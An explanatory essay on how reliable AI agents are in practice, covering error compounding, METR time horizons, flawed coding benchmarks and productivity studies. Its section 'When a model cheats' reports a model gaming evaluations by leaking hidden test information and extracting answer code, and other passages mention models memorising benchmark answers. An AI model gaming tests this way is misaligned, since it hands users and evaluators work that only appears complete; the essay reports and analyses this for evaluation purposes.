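OpenAI's choice of tests needs the most explanation, because the company defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the scores it highlighted for Astra come from mathematics problems and puzzle games. OpenAI has a benchmark for paid work, GDPval, with tasks from a range of occupations. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

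## Reliability: from a demonstration to a product

A demonstration shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how often it will. Before a company hands the work over to the agent, it needs to know the agent's reliability, meaning its success rate and how steady that rate is across repeated attempts and changed conditions.

### The march of nines

Karpathy led the development of self-driving software at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Patel that the experience had left him "very unimpressed by demos", and he called the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience each further nine takes about the same amount of work, but going from 90% to 99% prevents 900 failures in 10,000 attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 90.

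If each nine of reliability takes *W* months of work, the failure rate after *w* months is 10^(−*w*/*W*). A demonstration that works nine times out of ten represents only a fifth of the work for a product that needs five nines, or one failure in 100,000 attempts, even though the demonstration looks almost finished.

Karpathy's evidence came from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The drive went perfectly and Karpathy thought the product was very close, but it still took many years. He reckoned that his own team at Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

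An observer can learn very little about a self-driving car's reliability from one perfect drive. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A car that made one every 1,000 miles would make mistakes 400 times as often, yet it would complete a 20-mile demonstration without a mistake 98% of the time. If mistakes happen at random, a tester would need about 1.2 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that a car makes mistakes no more often than a person.

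That each nine takes the same amount of work is only a rule of thumb. Karpathy gave no failure rates, and he wasn't sure how many nines his team had gained. Products also differ in how many nines they need. He said the gap between demonstration and product is largest where failures do serious harm, as in driving. He said the same of professional software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, but not of "vibe coding", where people let a model write a program for fun or a quick experiment.

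Patel objected that much of the work on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down a side road. He argued that language models already have much of this, so using them in a new field might be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy agreed that a single model now has more general intelligence, but said that it still made many mistakes and that nobody knew exactly how much work this saved developers.

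Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs very little, while another driverless taxi requires a whole car. Karpathy conceded this almost entirely, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He added that law, insurance and public attitudes would still slow deployment. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected office agents to meet something similar.

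Patel's point about cost is the stronger of the two, and it applies to errors as well as to copies. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone uses it and can usually undo a bad change, but nobody can undo a collision. Software can therefore be useful with fewer nines than a car, as long as someone checks it. But an agent might do seven years of a programmer's work in much less time, so even a very rare kind of mistake could happen often. Karpathy has since revised his low opinion of coding agents, but the argument about nines doesn't depend on that opinion.

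### Driverless cars in late 2026

In the same interview, Karpathy said that self-driving was nowhere near done, that Waymo had very few cars and that they weren't economical. Waymo's commercial fleet was then about 2,000 cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, writes that it had grown to roughly 4,000 by October 2026, and cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet figures (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so these numbers are estimates. Since September, Waymo has run a commercial service without drivers in 13 American metropolitan areas.

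The most reliable figures come from California, where the state regulator collects them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which made it Waymo's busiest month in the state. But the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which gives some support to Karpathy's doubts about the economics.

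Waymo's own researchers compared the crash record of its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same areas, and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is far stronger evidence of safety than any demonstration, though the margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare, and the comparison predates much of the company's expansion.

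The cars also get help from people, as Brooks noted. When a car can't determine which lane to take, for example, it can stop and send a request to Waymo's remote staff, who choose the lane or draw a path for it. The staff mostly respond to such requests and don't steer the car all the time, so Karpathy overstated their role when he said that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". But their help makes the cars much more reliable, because a car that detects most of the situations it can't handle can usually stop and wait for help instead of risking an accident.

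Waymo's record supports both sides. The company needed more than a decade to get from a perfect drive to a few thousand cars, and General Motors closed its rival robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024 before it got that far. Yet Waymo's cars now carry passengers through ordinary traffic, where the company can't control other drivers. Waymo restricts its cars to streets it has chosen and mapped in detail, but these conditions are still much less controlled than the narrow-tool view implies.

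### How errors add up over a long task

Lawsen's arithmetic for the tokens of a puzzle solution also applies to the steps of an agent's task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the result, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
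| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that seems almost perfect over ten steps fails most tasks of a hundred steps. But each extra nine of reliability per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the agent equally dependable on tasks ten times as long. If developers add nines at a steady pace, the length of task an agent can manage grows exponentially. Slow progress towards a dependable product and very fast growth in task length can therefore be two measures of the same process.

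The table assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Neither is quite true. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm. Its chance of completing the task is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If each step of a 100-step task has a 99% chance of success, the whole task has a 37% chance. Correcting half of the errors raises that to 61%. Correcting nine out of ten raises it to 90%, the same as increasing the success rate per step to 99.9%.

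In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more than earlier ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. A programming mistake often produces an error message, but a wrong assumption in a market report usually doesn't, so being able to correct mistakes helps less in that kind of work.

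The share of tasks an agent completes also depends on whether its errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of all 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% chance of error. Errors can also cause further errors, which makes later steps more likely to fail than early ones.

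### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task agents can complete. It has collected about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Skilled people attempt many of them under timed conditions, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks it relies on an estimate. An agent then attempts each task several times. If *t* is the time a person needs, METR fits the agent's chance of success with the curve

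*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* and *β* are numbers it estimates for each model. The chance is 50% when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger *β* means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person would need, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists METR's current results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

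In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested several models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and release date | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
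| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals are wide, but not wide enough to account for the trend. Even the lowest plausible value for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks is about 25 times the highest one for GPT-4. The rate of growth is less certain. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the older tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR chose.

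The test is nearly too easy for newer models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these. None takes more than 30 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

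In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no later model by August, so nobody can use the list to judge whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring.

A different measure suggests that it hasn't stopped. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well OpenAI's September model does when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate partly because Astra solves nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. These numbers aren't comparable with METR's, which are for agents that can reason at length and use tools.

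### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

On its older set of tasks, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A user who needs it to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, could therefore give it tasks only about a tenth as long.

This gap is larger than simple compounding would produce. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of an isotope, by half over every period *h*:

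*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

For an 80% chance of success, *t* has to be 0.32*h*, about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes instead of 27. For a 99% chance, *t* has to be about *h*/69, and each additional nine in the success rate divides *t* by about ten.

Ord's model connects METR's measurements with Karpathy's rule. In the model, each additional nine of reliability requires a tenfold increase in the horizon, or about 3.3 doublings, so at a steady rate of growth each nine takes the same time. With a doubling time of 196 days, that is about 21 months, close to the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla. At the faster rate since 2023, it is about 14 months. The similarity to Tesla's pace may be partly a coincidence, since the model doesn't fit the 80% horizon well, and cars and programming tasks have little in common.

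Some of the discrepancy comes from METR's methods. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction of a mistake that had made 80% horizons too short. The curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could become steeper. Errors in the human completion times also tend to make 80% horizons too short. But 50% horizons were already four to six times as long as 80% horizons among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, so the assumption of a constant failure rate was probably too simple from the start.

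Ord himself gave it up in February 2026 and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. An agent that has got through the first hour might have understood the problem, which would make it less likely to fail in the second. If so, long tasks would be less of an obstacle than the table of steps suggests.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% risk of failure in every hour, and the other half are easy, with a 5% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. Of the attempts that survive, 20.5% fail in the second hour, although the risk hasn't changed for any task. Most of the failures were on hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are on easy ones. The same curve could arise even if the risk increased within every task.

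Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information, and Zhao used METR's records of them to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggested a rising risk, as would happen if errors led to more errors. But this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that separate attempts are independent. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A proper test would give agents the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this, it will remain unproven whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a long task.

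METR's measurements are more useful for judging whether reliability improves at all. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. If that pattern holds, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%. For a gap as large as that of Opus 4.5, the delay is about three and a half doublings, or 15 months at the rate since 2023. So even if a practitioner is right that this year's agents can't do half-day tasks dependably, next year's may be able to.

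METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, although many businesses would care about that one most. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's data therefore cover 90% reliability at best, while the "march of nines" that Karpathy describes continues well beyond that.

### When a model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as success when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness (METR, 2026). In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

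METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The figures differ because METR has few long tasks, and these largely determine a strong model's horizon. Several of these long tasks had no data left when the cheating attempts were excluded.

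METR called none of these figures robust. It thought Sol was not far beyond other leading models, judging by other test results from OpenAI and the general trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The lowest figure is the most relevant to a customer, because someone who orders a working program doesn't get one when the agent tricks the tests. But a model that cheats doesn't necessarily lack the ability to do the task. Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if cheating hadn't been possible, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The calculation based on independent steps doesn't account for cheating.

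### Whether agents succeed twice

An 80% success rate can describe two different kinds of agent. One completes the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest. The other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, so it has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. A company can learn which tasks to give the predictable agent, but it has to check everything the erratic one does.

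Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao summarises more detailed analyses of METR's repeated attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, it was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would have been four times shorter if the failure rate had been constant and the attempts independent.

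Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) reached a less favourable verdict in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each model five times on every task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked the models how confident they were.

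Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if four out of five succeed and 0.04 if three do. Scores were low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Over the two years, overall reliability, which also included robustness and how well the models predicted their own success, improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, while accuracy rose much faster.

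This measure is stricter than most customers would be. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency, while a successor that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36. Some of the lack of progress may therefore come from models beginning to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The overall score is also higher if an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing in every attempt, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants the right answer. The study also used one harness for each benchmark, and Astra's two results on the ARC games show how much a harness can affect results.

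Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when researchers merely reworded the instructions. In customer service, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

The models' stated confidence now matches their average success rate fairly well, so a model that reports 80% confidence tends to be right about 80% of the time. But on the general tasks, the models have become no better at identifying which attempts failed, and some of the newest have become worse. A Waymo car usually detects when it needs help, so it can turn an error into a delay. An agent that can't identify its failures can't signal when it needs help, so a person has to check all of its work.

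Rabanser and colleagues think this explains why coding assistants have spread so widely despite their errors, since a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

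## Test scores against real work

A model that solves 80% of the problems in a programming test won't necessarily solve 80% of a company's own programming problems. The score may be too high if the answers were in the model's training data, if the test tasks are tidier than a working programmer's, or if an automatic grader accepts work that a colleague would send back. It may be too low if the test rejects correct answers, or if a poor harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) prevents the model from using abilities it has.

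### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, was for a long time the programming test that AI companies quoted most often. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. The model then changes the code without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. The change has to pass all of them, including tests that failed on the old code and tests that check that nothing else has broken.

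OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

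Most of these faults made the test too strict. One problem was to make a program use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so they rejected working solutions that used any other name. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the problem described only one.

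Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other tests are sound, a model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best models were already so close to this score that their remaining failures were a poor measure of their ability.

The audit also found that models had an unfair advantage on some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have hinted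 at them, although OpenAI checked the strongest cases for hints. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

If a test requires a specific name that the task never mentions, a good programmer will fail it, but a model that remembers the original fix will pass. When tests are this strict and answers have leaked, scores can therefore reflect memory more than skill.

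OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of 286 tasks that a filter had flagged as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

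If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 73%, even by the lower count of broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 56 of them. Some of these probably had tests that would accept an incomplete solution, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The model may also have guessed or remembered what a strict test required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

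OpenAI sells the models that these benchmarks rank, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figure of 30% is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The software that runs a test can also distort the result, as Astra's two scores on the ARC games showed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found and fixed several faults in the framework it used for SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware used, because the computing setup may affect scores.

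### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the programmers who look after an open-source project, review each proposed change, or pull request, before merging it into the project's code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

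The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

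Some of the rejected changes were clumsy or ignored the project's style, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. A model could probably avoid many complaints about style if its instructions included the project's rules. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work, so METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. But the benchmark score is still higher than the share of changes that are usable.

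METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI reported. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the automatic tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had chosen problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely, and because a test can be unfair even if the change it rejected was also wrong. However, 27 problems are too few to show how often tests reject valid changes.

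### Two trials with experienced programmers

A benchmark leaves out the person who uses the model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

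The measure was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The programmers had predicted −24%, and after the trial they estimated −20%. Machine learning experts predicted −38% and economists −39%. The result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they had finished in 80 minutes but had actually needed 119.

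Programmers allowed to use AI could still work without it, so having the option shouldn't have slowed them down if they had correctly judged when AI would help. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time giving the model instructions, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown was partly due to the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects. A person who knows a program well can often fix it faster than they can explain it to a model.

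The trial is good evidence that these programmers overestimated the tools, but the interval barely excludes zero, and the participants were an unusual group. Someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time with the same models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) estimated that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw estimates alone don't establish that AI saved time.

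The trial probably missed much of the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they feared they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to ten hours out of 80, or 12.5% instead of 20%.

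METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have declined to take part for reasons unrelated to AI. Working time was also hard to measure because some participants did other tasks while an agent worked. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis of the trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to push the estimate up.

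The first trial's result is therefore out of date for today's coding tools. Its finding about perception remains more relevant, because it is a reason to distrust any productivity figure based on people's own estimates.

### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmarks use tasks from paid jobs. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet for an auditor. Other professionals in the same field compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI considers this approach less exposed to leaked answers and to the faults of automatic tests, because experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole.

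Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If graders preferred the model's work on most tasks, a reader might conclude that it could take over most of these jobs.

The Remote Labor Index suggested nearly the opposite. CAIS and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025, a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of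 projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 3.75%. Both results are too old to show what the leading models of autumn 2026 can do.

OSWorld, an older test of computer use, asks an agent to complete 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program then checks whether the resulting files and settings are correct. In 2024 people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. OSWorld 2.0 has since succeeded the original.

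Results on these tests differ partly because the tasks differ. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models handle well. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require video, sound or three-dimensional design, where the agent has to judge how its work looks or sounds. OSWorld mostly tests whether an agent can complete a short series of steps in a program, which may take a person only a few minutes.

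The grading matters at least as much. A model can win a GDPval comparison with flawed work if the human's version has worse flaws, whereas in the Remote Labor Index a single defect can make a whole project unacceptable. Errors add up across the parts of a project as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that does each of ten independent parts acceptably 80% of the time gets all ten right only 11% of the time. It could still compare well with a person on each part, so a high GDPval score and a low Remote Labor Index score don't contradict each other.

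A GDPval task also comes with the relevant files and a clear description of what to produce, so someone has already decided what needs doing. In most jobs, employees have to find the right files themselves, ask what a vague request means and notice when a request is a mistake. GDPval scores measure little of that work. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real contract, but the agent can't show the client a draft and revise it, as freelancers routinely do.

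### Output in companies

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the paper presents its results as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

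The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase could have had causes other than AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

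Nobody randomly assigned the tools, and the estimate depends on the method. A before-and-after comparison gives an average increase of 42% over the period after adoption. Two methods that compare users only with people who had not yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident about the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

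The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet a public target. Bug fixes increased faster than new features, but the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

The company also changed how it checked code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the reversal rate would not reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years.

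Developers can write much more code without releasing proportionally more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by only 30%.

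The difference is even larger for agents that work alongside a programmer. They raised the number of lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Agents tend to write wordy code, so lines changed is a poor measure of useful work. Adopting a tool may also coincide with a busy period. Adopting Docker, a tool without AI, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, compared with 109% for these agents.

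Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that has to follow the writing of code, such as review and preparation for release. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work done by AI and *H* the human effort at the next stage. With both equal to 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of AI work can't raise it above 1.26 unless people do more as well. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights would produce such a ceiling. It would rise if AI took over the reviewing too.

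Customers have seen even less of the increase. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps grew moderately, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

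In an August 2026 survey of managers by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. Such a survey can't detect companies whose benefit grew from small to large, and managers may not know how much of their profit comes from AI. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that rising use quickly leads more companies to profit from AI.

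### How much code AI writes

AI companies often cite much more impressive numbers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google said as early as October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Both companies sell coding models, and outsiders can't check either figure.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much AI has increased output. Suppose programmers used to write 100 lines a day. If they now write 20 and AI writes 80, AI's share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If they still write 100 and AI adds 400, the share is also 80% but output has grown fivefold. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were eventually labeled as AI-written, while output per developer roughly doubled.

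Public records show lower shares, but they miss AI use that leaves no trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A project counts as an adopter even if an agent wrote only a little of its code, so this range isn't comparable with Anthropic's 80%.

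In a late-2025 survey described in O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, 132 Anthropic engineers also reported that AI had boosted their productivity by 50%. They may be right, but the programmers in METR's first trial were sure that they had become faster, and they were mistaken.

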